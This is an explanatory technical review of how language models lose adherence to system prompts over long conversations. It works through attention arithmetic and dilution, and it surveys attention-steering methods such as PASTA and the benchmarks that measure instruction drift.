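# Attention-level methods for keeping early instructions influential in long contexts

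## How a model attends to its system prompt

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation to set a language model's persona, rules or task. The prompt stays in the model's input throughout, yet models often follow it less closely as the conversation grows. Researchers call this instruction drift, or persona drift when the prompt sets a persona. Some developers counter it by repeating the instruction, others by retraining the model. Attention-level methods instead change how much the early text influences the model each time it computes the next word.

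*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a model losing its assigned persona in a long conversation. The system prompt told Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to play the fictional vampire Lestat de Lioncourt and never to reveal that it was an AI, even under direct questioning. With no prior conversation, the model answered a question about inflicting pain in the vampire's florid voice. After 102 rounds of friendly interview (a round is one user message and one reply), it answered the same question with a stock refusal. In reply to another question at that point, it said it was "programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant". Refusing may well have been the better answer, but the model had dropped the persona while the system prompt was still in its context. Gemma's longest dialogue was about 75,000 tokens, and the model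 can take in 131,000.

Models also follow plain rules less reliably as a conversation goes on. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, gave eleven models a single rule in the first turn, and average accuracy fell by 26% by turn 50. Reminders only partly help. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested five kinds of reminder on four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and none eliminated the drift.

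### From text to attention weights

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and appends it to the text. Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers that each add something to it. Most of the arithmetic in a layer works on one token at a time, and only attention moves information between tokens. A system prompt can therefore affect the thousandth token of a conversation only through attention, either directly or through tokens in between that already carry some of its influence. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) calls the indirect route "relay".

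Every layer contains many attention heads, which work side by side, each with its own learned settings. A Llama model with about 7 billion parameters has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, 1,024 in all. For each token, a head multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, the current one included. The comparison is a dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results), divided by the square root of the vectors' length. This gives the attention logit $s_i$, a raw score for token $i$. A function called softmax turns the logits into weights:

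$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

The weights are all positive and sum to one. The head multiplies each token's value vector by that token's weight and outputs the sum. An earlier token's weight, which is computed from queries and keys, therefore determines how much its value vector contributes to the output.

Suppose a system prompt is simplified to the single token "French", the user's message adds "visit" and "London", and an attention head gives the three tokens logits of 1, 0 and 2. The exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. About a quarter of the head's output comes from the instruction and two thirds from "London".

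This calculation does not depend on word order. Most current models add order through rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key vector by an angle proportional to its position. The logit then depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content.

### Attention share and dilution

The attention share of an instruction is the sum of a head's weights on the instruction's tokens. In the example it is 0.245. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, write it as

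$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{instruction}} a_i$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens so far. Each head has its own share, and the share changes with every token the model writes, so any single figure for a whole model is either an average or a selection. The curve that Li and colleagues plotted belongs to one head in the 24th layer of LLaMA2-7B.

The simplest reason the system prompt's share of attention falls is that the prompt stays the same length while the context grows. If a head attends uniformly, with the same logit for every token, a 100-token system prompt receives 10% of the attention in a 1,000-token context and 1% in a 10,000-token context. Xiang notes that a fixed prompt's share under uniform attention shrinks as $1/t$.

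The instruction's share of attention also falls when logits are unequal, though less sharply. The share is $S/(S+R)$, where $S$ is the sum of the exponentiated logits over the instruction's tokens and $R$ is the sum over all other tokens. Every new token adds a positive amount to $R$, so the share falls unless the instruction's logits rise or those of the competing tokens fall. Keeping the 100-token prompt at 10% of attention while the context grows from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens would require its logits to rise by about 2.4 relative to the rest, which multiplies $S$ by 11.

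*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a user tells a model to begin every response with the letter r and to stay under 200 words. The model followed the first-letter rule at turn 1, when its input was about 65 tokens long, but broke it at turn 4, with 479 tokens, and again at turn 10, with 2,369. If the instruction is about 25 tokens long, its share under uniform attention would be 38% at turn 1, 5% at turn 4 and 1% at turn 10. This pattern is consistent with dilution, but one conversation is weak evidence, and the failure at turn 4 has another possible explanation. The user had asked for an email, and both the model's reply and the one produced with the paper's own method began with "Subject", as emails do. That method reinserts the instruction in every input, so distance cannot fully explain the failure. At turn 10, the method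 did produce a reply beginning with r.

Trained heads do not attend uniformly. In the head that Li and colleagues tracked, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, which smooth dilution would not produce. Xiang proved that, under certain conditions and for a fixed continuation, a prompt's effect on the model's internal state fades roughly as $1/t$ in the very long run. The bound is too loose to be informative at the lengths measured in trained models.

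Share of attention is also an imperfect measure of influence. An attention weight only scales a token's value vector, so a head can place a large weight on a token whose value vector adds almost nothing to the output. *HIPO* (2026), which tracks the same sum for system prompts, warns that attention weights are not strict causal proof. Li and colleagues observed attention decay, the fall in share, alongside persona drift and proposed it only as a hypothesis about the cause.

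### Adding to a logit

If a low share is the problem, the obvious remedy is to raise the instruction's logits. Adding a constant $B$ to a token's logit has a simple effect, because

$$e^{s_i + B} = e^{B} \times e^{s_i}$$

The exponential of a token's logit is its unnormalised weight, before softmax divides by the total. Adding $B$ to the logit therefore multiplies this weight by $e^B$, and multiplying the weight by $m$ is the same as adding $\ln m$ to the logit. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out this equivalence in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* and treat the two forms as interchangeable. Most attention-steering methods are versions of this step. They differ in which tokens they pick (the span), which heads they modify and how large they make $B$.

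In the three-token example, adding 1 to the logit of "French" raises its exponential from 2.72 to 7.39. The total rises to 15.78, and the weights become 0.468 for "French", 0.063 for "visit" and 0.468 for "London". The instruction's weight grows by a factor of 1.9 rather than 2.72 because softmax divides by a larger total. The other two tokens each lose about 30% of their weight, and the ratio between them stays the same.

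For a whole instruction with share $\pi$, the new share after multiplication by $m$ is

$$\pi' = \frac{m\pi}{m\pi + 1 - \pi}$$

A useful running case is a head that gives 5% of its attention to the instruction.

| Multiplier $m$ | Equivalent bias $B$ | New share on the instruction | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0 | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 5 | 1.61 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
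| 10 | 2.30 | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| 19 | 2.94 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 4.61 | 84% | 16% |

Attention weights sum to one, so any attention the instruction gains is taken from the user's question and the rest of the conversation, as the last column shows. This can cause over-focus, in which a steered model obeys the instruction but neglects the question or other context it needs. Leaving the instruction's weight alone and dividing every other token's unnormalised weight by $m$ gives the same table, so a method that suppresses the rest of the text runs the same risk as one that boosts the instruction.

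The same bias also affects heads unequally. With $m = 10$, a head with 50% of its attention on the system prompt goes to 91%, while a head that starts at 0.1% reaches only 1%. Much of the later work on choosing heads responds to this unevenness.

A constant bias also does not stop dilution. If the text competing with the instruction grows tenfold, the share of attention that the 5% head gives the instruction drops to about 0.5%. A multiplier of 10 brings the share back to 5%, but it keeps falling as the conversation continues. To hold the share steady, the bias must grow with the logarithm of the context length, a form that Xiang tested.

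### The KV cache and fused kernels

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later text never changes them. The model can therefore compute them once and store them in a KV cache. In a first pass, called prefill, it processes the whole input and fills the cache. Each generation step then computes one new query, key and value per head and reads the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache.

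As long as the cache stays in place, the system prompt's stored keys and values are the same at turn 40 as at turn 1. Drift therefore comes from changes in the queries and in the amount of other text competing for attention weight. A designer can intervene by adjusting the attention logits at every step or by editing the stored vectors once.

The cache takes up a lot of memory. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each of the 1,024 heads stores two vectors of 128 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, that is about half a megabyte per token, or roughly 2 gigabytes for the model's full context of 4,096 tokens.

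Fused attention kernels, of which FlashAttention is the best known, speed up attention by avoiding the full table of attention weights, which would have 100 million entries per head for a 10,000-token input. They process the keys and values in blocks, keep running totals for the softmax and discard the individual weights as they go. This is faster because moving data in and out of memory limits attention speed more than arithmetic does. A steering method that changes individual logits or weights may need the full table. According to Zeng and colleagues, such methods fall back on slower code at every generation step and can make generation up to 2.4 times slower.

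### Criteria for judging a fix

A test should first measure adherence, and do so over many turns. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that a model's behaviour in the first round was a poor guide to its behaviour later, so a method that works well on single questions may do little for a long dialogue. For the instruction "Always reply in French", Li and colleagues scored adherence with a few lines of code that return a language detector's confidence that the reply is French. A persona's tone has no such check, so researchers usually use another language model as the judge. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared their judge with a human rater on 250 items. The two agreed almost perfectly on whether a reply was a refusal, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.96 (1 is full agreement, 0 is what chance would give). Kappa was only 0.12 on which of two general answers was better, partly because both answers were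 often equally good. Small gains on a judged quality score therefore deserve some suspicion.

A reply can score well on adherence and still be poor. The French detector gives any French text a full score, so a separate test has to check that the reply addresses the user's question. Fluency also needs its own measure, commonly perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to ordinary text. Perplexity can miss some problems. When Xiang applied a mild bias that grew with the context, adherence rose and perplexity worsened only slightly, but the model began echoing the instruction in its replies.

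General ability is the model's performance on tasks unrelated to the instruction. Li and colleagues measured it with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. Nearly every method has a setting for its strength, and a stronger setting tends to increase adherence but reduce general ability more, so they compared methods only at settings that lowered MMLU scores by about the same amount. That is a fair rule, though an exam score is little evidence of how well a model converses. Some of the loss may also come from the persona rather than the method. In the dialogues of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models with a persona followed other instructions less well than models without one, and the gap narrowed as the persona faded. A method that fully restored the persona would probably bring back some of that gap too.

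Speed and memory use determine whether the method is practical. The simplest alternative is to repeat the system prompt. Putting a 100-token prompt before each of 30 user messages requires no access to the model's internals and works with the fast kernels unchanged, but it adds 3,000 tokens. In the Llama 2 model above, those tokens take up about 1.6 gigabytes of cache and nearly three quarters of the context window.

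## 2023: steering attention toward marked text

Repeating a system prompt lengthens the context. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, November 2023) proposed changing the attention weights instead and leaving the text alone. The method, called PASTA (post-hoc attention steering approach), works on a trained model without retraining. The team wanted an equivalent of the bold and italics that writers use for emphasis. The user marks a span of the prompt, such as the instruction at its end, and selected attention heads give that span far more weight. Researchers have since compared newer methods with PASTA, including one from 2025 that boosts instructions in every head and one from July 2026 that edits the stored values of instructions.

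### The calculation

PASTA starts from a head's finished weights $a_i$, after softmax. It multiplies the weight of every unmarked token by a small constant $\alpha$ and then divides all the weights by their new total $C$, so that they again sum to one:

$$a_i' = \begin{cases} a_i / C & \text{if token } i \text{ is marked} \\ \alpha\, a_i / C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad C = \pi + \alpha(1 - \pi)$$

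Here $\pi$ is the marked span's share of attention before steering. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01. In the running example, the other tokens' combined attention shrinks from 0.95 to 0.0095 and the total becomes 0.0595, so the instruction's share rises from 5% to 84%.

Adding 4.6 to the marked tokens' logits would give the same result, but Zhang and colleagues shrank the unmarked weights because that is numerically more stable than scaling up the marked ones. The code released with *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, 2023) makes the change through the attention mask, a table of numbers that the model already adds to its logits to stop tokens from attending to later ones.

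Scaling also preserves the ratios among the marked tokens' weights. Adding a large constant to each weight would make them nearly equal and lose the head's original weighting of the words in the instruction. The team warns against setting $\alpha$ to zero, which would stop the steered heads from attending to any of the rest of the prompt.

### Choosing the heads

PASTA steers only some attention heads, which the team found through a procedure called profiling. They took 1,000 training examples from each of four tasks. For each task, they steered one head at a time, recorded the model's score on the examples, and ranked the heads by score. They then took the best few hundred heads from each ranking and kept those that appeared in all four lists.

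Profiling the 1,024 attention heads of LLaMA-7B on four tasks takes 4,096 evaluations of 1,000 examples each, or about 4.1 million prompts. Each model needs to be profiled only once, and fewer examples may be enough. When the team profiled LLaMA-7B for a single task with 200 examples instead of 1,000, the share of replies in the correct format fell only from 95.6% to 95.0%.

Fifty-three heads ranked in the top 400 for all four tasks, compared with about 24 expected if the rankings were unrelated. Some heads seem useful for steering in general, although three of the four tasks used the same kind of text, which may account for part of the overlap. The example list in the released code has 15 heads, all in the first 12 of the model's 32 layers.

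### Results on four tasks

Two of the tasks test whether the model follows instructions. In JSON formatting, the model reads a short biography and must give the person's occupation as JSON. In pronoun changing, it must replace "she" and "he" with "they". In both tasks, the marked span is the instruction at the end of the prompt.

The other two test whether the model uses a particular part of its context. In BiasBios, the model must identify a person's occupation, and the marked span is the first sentence of the biography, which mentions it. In CounterFact, the model is given an old fact followed by a new one that contradicts it, and the marked span is the new fact. For example, the new fact might be that the basketball player Kevin Garnett now plays baseball.

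The table gives LLaMA-7B's scores in percent. The averages also include a stricter pronoun score and a version of CounterFact with reworded questions.

| Method | Valid JSON | Correct JSON content | Pronouns changed | BiasBios | CounterFact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt (zero-shot) | 60.0 | 54.9 | 71.8 | 87.4 | 58.5 | 67.3 |
| Asterisks around the span | 18.6 | 12.7 | 39.1 | 90.6 | 57.7 | 49.4 |
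| Quotation marks around the span | 4.6 | 4.2 | 20.6 | 89.8 | 58.1 | 42.2 |
| Three worked examples (few-shot) | 84.9 | 73.6 | 59.1 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 73.5 |
| PASTA, tested task left out of profiling | 88.2 | 49.1 | 83.7 | 93.5 | 98.8 | 85.9 |
| PASTA, tested task included | 96.6 | 85.1 | 96.4 | 95.3 | 99.6 | 95.5 |

The 95.5% average depends on having 1,000 labelled examples of the task. A developer with a new instruction would more likely see something like 85.9%, which is still well above the results for the plain prompt and the worked examples. But in that setting, steering raised valid JSON from 60.0% to 88.2% while lowering accuracy on the occupation from 54.9% to 49.1%.

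Putting asterisks or quotation marks around text, which a person would read as emphasis, made performance much worse on both instruction tasks and slightly better on BiasBios. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such markers are too rare in the training data for a model to learn what they mean.

PASTA also made the model less sensitive to how the instruction was worded. With a shorter JSON instruction that included no sample of the format, the share of outputs that were valid JSON fell from 60.0% to 36.0% under the plain prompt, but only from 96.6% to 87.4% with steering.

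### Too many heads, or the wrong ones

Steering all 1,024 heads on the JSON task gave worse results than no steering, probably because every head focused on the instruction and none could supply information from the biography needed for the answer. Steering a single layer or head gave results that varied widely depending on which one was chosen.

Steering more heads made LLaMA-7B comply with the instruction more often, but beyond some point its JSON content became less accurate and its text less fluent. The team recommends steering 50 to 150 heads.

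Steering can improve a model's formatting while making its content less accurate. With 153 heads steered, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, produced valid JSON 91.5% of the time, up from 28.8%, but the content was correct only 18.6% of the time, down from 25.1%. A test of format alone would not have detected this drop. The choice of heads was probably the cause, since steering heads picked for the JSON task alone gave 85.7% valid JSON and 79.4% correct content on the same model.

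Fluency fell too. The team measured it by the variety of two- and three-word sequences in the output, which is low when a model repeats itself. On pronoun changing, with that task left out of profiling, LLaMA-7B's fluency score fell from 6.10 to 4.62 and GPT-J's from 5.91 to 3.00. The team discarded any result with a fluency score below 3.0, so they only narrowly kept GPT-J's 91.6% accuracy on that task. They did not test general ability on unrelated tasks.

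### Follow-ups in 2024

Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *It Is Not About What You Say*, tested PASTA on reading comprehension in 24 settings, combining four models, three datasets and two orders of question and passage. Average accuracy was 43.2% with no emphasis, 49.4% with steering and 48.7% with the best text marker, which put the word "emphasize" in angle brackets on either side of the span. Steering beat every marker in only 6 of the 24 settings.

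The gap between steering and the best marker is too small to mean much. The scoring counted an output as correct only if it contained the exact reference answer, and it accepted 58% of Llama 2's answers in a setting where a manual check of 100 accepted 82%. The marker's average also includes runs that emphasised the question and passage together, an option that steering lacks. Still, adding a few words came close to matching steering, which needs thousands of profiling runs. Putting the passage before the question, with no emphasis, added 13.5 points on average. When the passage came first and was the marked span, steering cut GPT-J's accuracy from 46.2% to 41.7% on AdversarialQA, a set of questions written to defeat earlier models.

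PASTA needs someone to mark the span to emphasize. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AutoPASTA, a version in which the model chooses the span itself. The model first quotes the sentence that best supports an answer, a small text-matching model finds the closest sentence in the passage, and the main model then answers with its attention steered toward that sentence. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one paragraph, Llama 3 8B's exact-match accuracy rose from 42.6% to 58.1%. Adding the quoted sentence to the prompt as ordinary text did not help.

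Steering toward the whole passage reached 54.9%. This means about four fifths of AutoPASTA's gain came from favouring the passage over the rest of the prompt, and only about a fifth from finding the right sentence.

In the AutoPASTA experiments, accuracy also did not change dramatically when the team varied the strength factor of 100 between 50 and 3,000. In the running case, the instruction would receive most of the head's attention across that range, from 72% to 99%. The team also cut profiling from 1,024 evaluations per task to 224 by testing whole layers first, and then only the heads in the best six layers. This method found slightly better heads.

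AutoPASTA needs two model calls per question, and it changes how the model processes the passage each time. The model therefore cannot reuse the passage's stored keys and values (the KV cache) for the next question, as Gu, Yao and colleagues point out in *LLMSTEER*. On their hardware, an 8-billion-parameter Llama took 2.04 seconds to process a 5,000-token context, compared with 0.039 seconds to process a new question when the context was already cached. A system prompt is an easier case because the steered span stays the same throughout the conversation, so a cache built under steering remains valid.

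Estimates of PASTA's speed depend on whether they include profiling. Zhang's code page excludes it and lists no increase in inference time. Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, spread the profiling time over their test problems and got 48.8 seconds per problem, against 7.7 for the unmodified model. With this extra time, PASTA raised the share of programs that passed all their tests by 1.2 percentage points. PASTA also doesn't reduce memory traffic. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) points out that PASTA reweights tokens in a fully loaded cache, so the model still reads every stored key and value.

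Tian and Zhang found that, in five code-writing models, the user's prompt received a shrinking share of attention as the program grew. To counter this without modifying attention, their method runs the model with and without the important part of the prompt and amplifies the difference between the two sets of predictions. This gained 7.7 points at 9.8 seconds per problem, but it had the advantage of running only after a first attempt had failed the tests. Without that feedback, the average gain on HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, was 4.7 points.

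Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, steered attention toward the user's text. They had noticed that chat models attend less to a passage when the chat format labels it as the user's, and that most of them then become worse at finding a sentence hidden in it. Llama 2 13B Chat found 95.8% of the target words without the labels and 92.1% with them. In each layer, the team picked the head that attended most to the user's text and steered it toward the whole user message. This raised recall to 93.8%, recovering a little under half of the loss.

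On DROP, a reading test that also requires arithmetic, the same model's score fell from 46.2 to 45.8, and the 7-billion-parameter version's barely changed. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that steering may impair other abilities, but changes this small could be noise. They could test only these two models, with contexts of 4,000 tokens, because steering individual heads is incompatible with several fast attention implementations. The loss of attention to user text matters more for system prompts, since steering chat models toward the system prompt is likely to make it worse if they already give the user's words too little attention.

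### From short prompts to long conversations

None of these studies tested whether a model keeps a persona over many turns. Zhang and colleagues' 2023 experiments used single prompts, each with a short biography or a pair of facts, and scored one reply. The instruction usually came last, whereas a system prompt comes before the whole conversation. One variant of the JSON task was closer to a system prompt because it put the instruction before the biography. In that variant, steering raised LLaMA-7B's rate of valid JSON from 57.9% to 97.1% and its rate of correct content from 54.2% to 87.1%. PASTA can therefore strengthen an instruction that comes before other text, at least when that text is about a paragraph long.

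LLaMA-7B and GPT-J are also long obsolete, and neither was trained to follow instructions. The team ran a smaller test on Vicuna-7B, a chat model built from LLaMA-7B, which had less room to improve. It already changed pronouns correctly 95.7% of the time without steering. On the JSON task, steering the general-purpose heads found in LLaMA-7B raised the share of valid JSON only from 65.4% to 66.1% and reduced correct content from 61.8% to 56.0%. Steering heads chosen for that task alone raised valid JSON to 90.5% and correct content to 86.5%.

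PASTA's multiplier is fixed, so dilution would still weaken its effect in a long conversation. With ten times as much competing text, the share of attention that the steered head in the running case gives to the marked text falls from 84% to about 34%. A stronger setting would keep that share high for longer, but in a short conversation it would leave almost no attention for the user's latest message. Profiling would be harder too, since testing 1,024 heads on 1,000 persona prompts would produce about a million replies for another language model to judge.

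## Early 2024: measuring how instructions fade in dialogue

Three months after PASTA, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024; first titled *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*) introduced a benchmark for longer conversations. It tracks how well a chatbot follows its system prompt from round to round. A short program scores every answer, so the benchmark needs no human raters or judge model.

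### Two chatbots and a probe question

Two copies of the same model talk to each other, one playing the user and the other acting as the agent under test. Each has its own system prompt, which the other never sees. The simulated user opens with a randomly chosen conversation starter, and the two then exchange messages for eight rounds.

After the conversation ends, the researchers return to each round in the transcript, replace the user's message with a fixed probe question and have the agent answer again. A program scores each new answer between 0 and 1. The probes and their answers are never added to the conversation, so one conversation yields eight scores without any probe affecting the others.

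In one example, the conversation starts with a question about celebrity culture, and the two copies have these settings:

| | Simulated user | Agent under test |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Be very happy and respond with lots of joy | Always reply in French |
| Probe question | Describe the most disappointing experience you had | What do you do in London as a tourist? |
| Scoring program | A sentiment analyser's score for the reply | A language detector's confidence that the reply is French |

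The benchmark has 100 hand-written system prompts in five categories: multiple-choice answers, the agent's character, the format of an answer, facts to memorise and the language of the reply. Some prompts have a probe designed to get the model to break the instruction, such as the request for a disappointing experience. The rest use a neutral probe picked at random from a shared set.

The average has no natural unit because it combines scores from such different programs. A language detector usually returns a score near 0 or 1, while a sentiment scorer can return any value in between. A 10% fall in the average therefore does not mean that one reply in ten breaks its instruction.

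### Drift within eight rounds

Li and colleagues ran 200 conversations, each with a random pair of system prompts, on LLaMA2-chat-70B, a 2023 open-weight model from Meta. The agent's average score for following its system prompt fell gradually over eight rounds. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k scored higher, but its score still fell by about 10%.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the agent picked up the simulated user's instruction. They gave the agent the simulated user's probe and scored the answer with the simulated user's program. In the example above, they would ask the French-speaking agent about a disappointing experience and measure how cheerful it sounds. This score rose as the conversation went on, even though the agent had seen only the simulated user's messages and never the instruction to be happy. They point out that an attacker might exploit this. They also tested a simulated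 user with no system prompt, and concluded that the simulated user's instruction did not cause the agent's drift.

Having two models talk to each other is inexpensive, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues object that it mixes the effect of a long dialogue with the effect of one model talking to another. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) found evidence that the second effect is real. They adapted the probe method to dialogues between newer models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus) and compared a standard transcript with role labels to a version of the same history that labelled each message as the reading model's own or its partner's. Relabelling reduced persona drift in all three models and, in human checks, it eliminated "echoing", in which one model gradually mirrors the other.

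Both versions had the same words in the same order, so some of the drift in such dialogues comes from confusion about who said what. Such confusion probably explains less of the 2024 result, because Li and colleagues used Llama 2's chat format, which separates the agent's replies from the user's messages.

### Attention within and between turns

Li and colleagues used 12 conversations to plot an attention curve for a single head. The curve is nearly flat within each reply and falls sharply between replies. If attention were instead diluted uniformly as the context grew, the system prompt's share would fall no matter who was writing. For example, if a 100-token system prompt sat in a 1,000-token context when the agent started a 200-token reply, its share would fall from 10% to 8.3% during the reply, then to 7.1% during a 200-token message from the user.

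The prompt's measured share of attention can stay level while the agent writes only if the agent's new tokens attract very little weight or the prompt's own logits rise to compensate. The user's messages, in contrast, must shift considerable weight away from the prompt. Li and colleagues infer that the decay is specific to chatbots, since a model that only continues a text never has to process someone else's words.

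That inference may be too broad, because in Tian and Zhang's code-writing models the prompt's share of attention shrank during a single program, without any user interruption. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) averages attention over layers instead of following one head, and reports that the share of any single past turn falls as the dialogue grows. This result fits both accounts.

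Li and colleagues compared LLaMA2-7B with its chat version, which Meta had trained further on human feedback. The system prompt received a larger share of attention in the chat model, but that share still fell from round to round. The team takes this as a sign that training on human feedback combats drift, although the comparison measured only attention.

### The cone argument

Li and colleagues also explain the level stretches and the drops geometrically, using the idea of a convex cone. A convex cone is the set of all vectors that can be made by stretching or shrinking some starting vectors and adding them together, without subtracting. On a flat map, arrows pointing north and east generate the whole north-eastern quarter. Adding another arrow inside that quarter leaves the cone unchanged, while adding one that points south enlarges it to the entire eastern half.

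Attention weights are always positive, so a head's output is a sum of stretched value vectors, with no subtraction. The proof then runs as follows:

1. The vectors of the system prompt's tokens lie in some narrow cone.
2. Each head's learned matrices turn any vector in the cone into another vector in the cone. This is an assumption.
3. Whatever a layer adds to a token's vector therefore lies in the cone, and so does the result.
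4. The same holds after every layer, so the vector of the next token is in the cone too, and the argument repeats for each token the agent writes.

The agent can thus write indefinitely without leaving the region that its system prompt occupies. The theorem allows for some imprecision. If the part of each vector that sticks out of the cone's dimensions is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its length, and the cone's vectors all lie within an angle $\theta$ of one direction, then the agent's tokens stick out by at most

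$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\epsilon^2 + \cos^2\theta\,(1-\epsilon^2)}}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\theta = 60°$, the bound is about 0.2. It does not grow with the length of the reply.

User messages come from outside the model, and their vectors can point in any direction. If the user tokens were completely random, the cone would almost certainly fill the whole space after slightly more than $4D$ of them, where $D$ is the number of entries in each vector. LLaMA2-70B-chat uses vectors with 8,192 entries, so this would take about 32,800 tokens, eight times what the model can read at once. Even if the tokens were not random, the cone would need at least 8,193 vectors to fill the space, which is still more than the model can read at once, so the cone never fills the space in a real conversation.

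A second result applies when the conversation only partly expands the prompt's cone, from $d_1$ to $d_2$ dimensions. The original cone then makes up at most about $\epsilon^{d_2-d_1}$ of the new volume. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, each added dimension divides this bound by ten.

The proof describes a heavily simplified model. The model leaves out the steps in each layer that process tokens one at a time, feeds its output vector straight back in as the next token instead of picking a word from the vocabulary, and gives every vector a length of one. Li and colleagues checked the last simplification against LLaMA2-7B-chat and found that most word vectors have lengths close to one. They rely on earlier studies of neural networks to support the narrow cone. The proof depends heavily on the assumption in step 2, but they give no evidence that trained heads satisfy it.

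Li and colleagues treat the shrinking share of volume as similar to the shrinking share of attention, but they do not derive one from the other. A cone depends only on which directions the tokens cover, whereas attention share also depends on how many tokens there are. If the agent's new tokens resemble those of its system prompt, they might compete for attention about as strongly as the prompt's tokens do, and 200 of them should lower the prompt's share. The geometric argument makes it plausible that user text weakens the prompt's influence more than the agent's own text does, but it does not explain why the prompt's share of attention stays level during a reply.

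### Why falling together does not prove cause

Li and colleagues offered attention decay only as a hypothesis about drift. Their evidence that the two occur together is also weak, because the published drift scores come from the 70-billion-parameter chat model, while the published attention curve comes from a single head in the 7-billion-parameter one.

Even within a single model, almost anything that changes with conversation length would correlate with adherence. A longer context contains more of the other speaker's style, and each reply that ignores the instruction becomes an example for the next. Either could cause drift without any loss of attention to the prompt. Drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that, in dialogues of over 100 rounds, models lost more of their persona when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when an interviewer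 asked about the character.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to training. Developers train models to continue text or to answer in a single round, then deploy them in open-ended conversations. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a method for training models to follow instructions at adjustable strengths, gives this idea some support. After training on single replies only, the model's overall score had dropped to 0.75 by the tenth turn of a conversation in which the instruction appeared once. When half of the training requests included earlier conversation turns, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 over all ten turns. Such training may work by changing where the model attends, so the training and attention explanations are compatible.

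A test of whether declining attention to the prompt causes drift has to change the attention without changing the conversation. Split-softmax, the remedy Li and colleagues based on this hypothesis, does so by directly increasing the prompt's share of attention. Even if the remedy worked, that would not prove the hypothesis, since extra attention to the prompt could offset drift that had another cause. Experiments in October 2026 tested the causal claim itself.

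### Drift in models of 2025 and 2026

LLaMA2-chat-70B and gpt-3.5-turbo-16k are now outdated, but newer models drift too. How much they drift depends heavily on what the instruction asks for. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested plain rules on seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows their results alongside the no-intervention results of Xiang and Leins and colleagues.

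| Source | Models | Instruction and measure | Early score | Late score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Answer only in French: share of text in French | 90% (turn 1) | 81–87% (turns 2–8) |
| Zhu and Yuan | Seven models | One rule: replies that do the task and keep the rule | 90.9% (turn 3) | 90.0% (turn 12) |
| Zhu and Yuan | Six of the seven | One rule about numbers, format or logic: replies that comply | 94.4% (turn 12) | 90.3% (turn 50) |
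| Leins and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two others | Student with ADHD: symptom score from 0 to 54 | 27.5 (turn 4) | 7.6 (turn 28) |

Six of the seven models Zhu and Yuan tested barely changed over 12 turns. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 64% to 54% and accounted for 47 of the 79 failures. But each length had only 25 test items, so its drop amounts to two or three items. The other six models failed 4 of 72 items at turn 12 and 7 of 72 at turn 50. All five failures on numerical rules at turn 50 involved counting something within the reply, which suggests the models had more trouble carrying out the rules than remembering them. The paper's scores by type of rule do not average to its overall scores, so the figures by turn are safer to rely on.

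Personas fared much worse. In the test by Leins and colleagues, the model played a student telling a friend about the school day, and four judge models rated the symptoms visible in each stretch of four turns. The score fell by nearly three quarters over 14 replies. Some of that drop could reflect a change of subject, because some stories give a student more occasion to seem distracted than others. But reminders had a clear effect. When the team repeated the full persona on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals with a reminder and fell by an average of 5.2 across those without. The 5.2-point drop includes the steep early decline before the first reminder.

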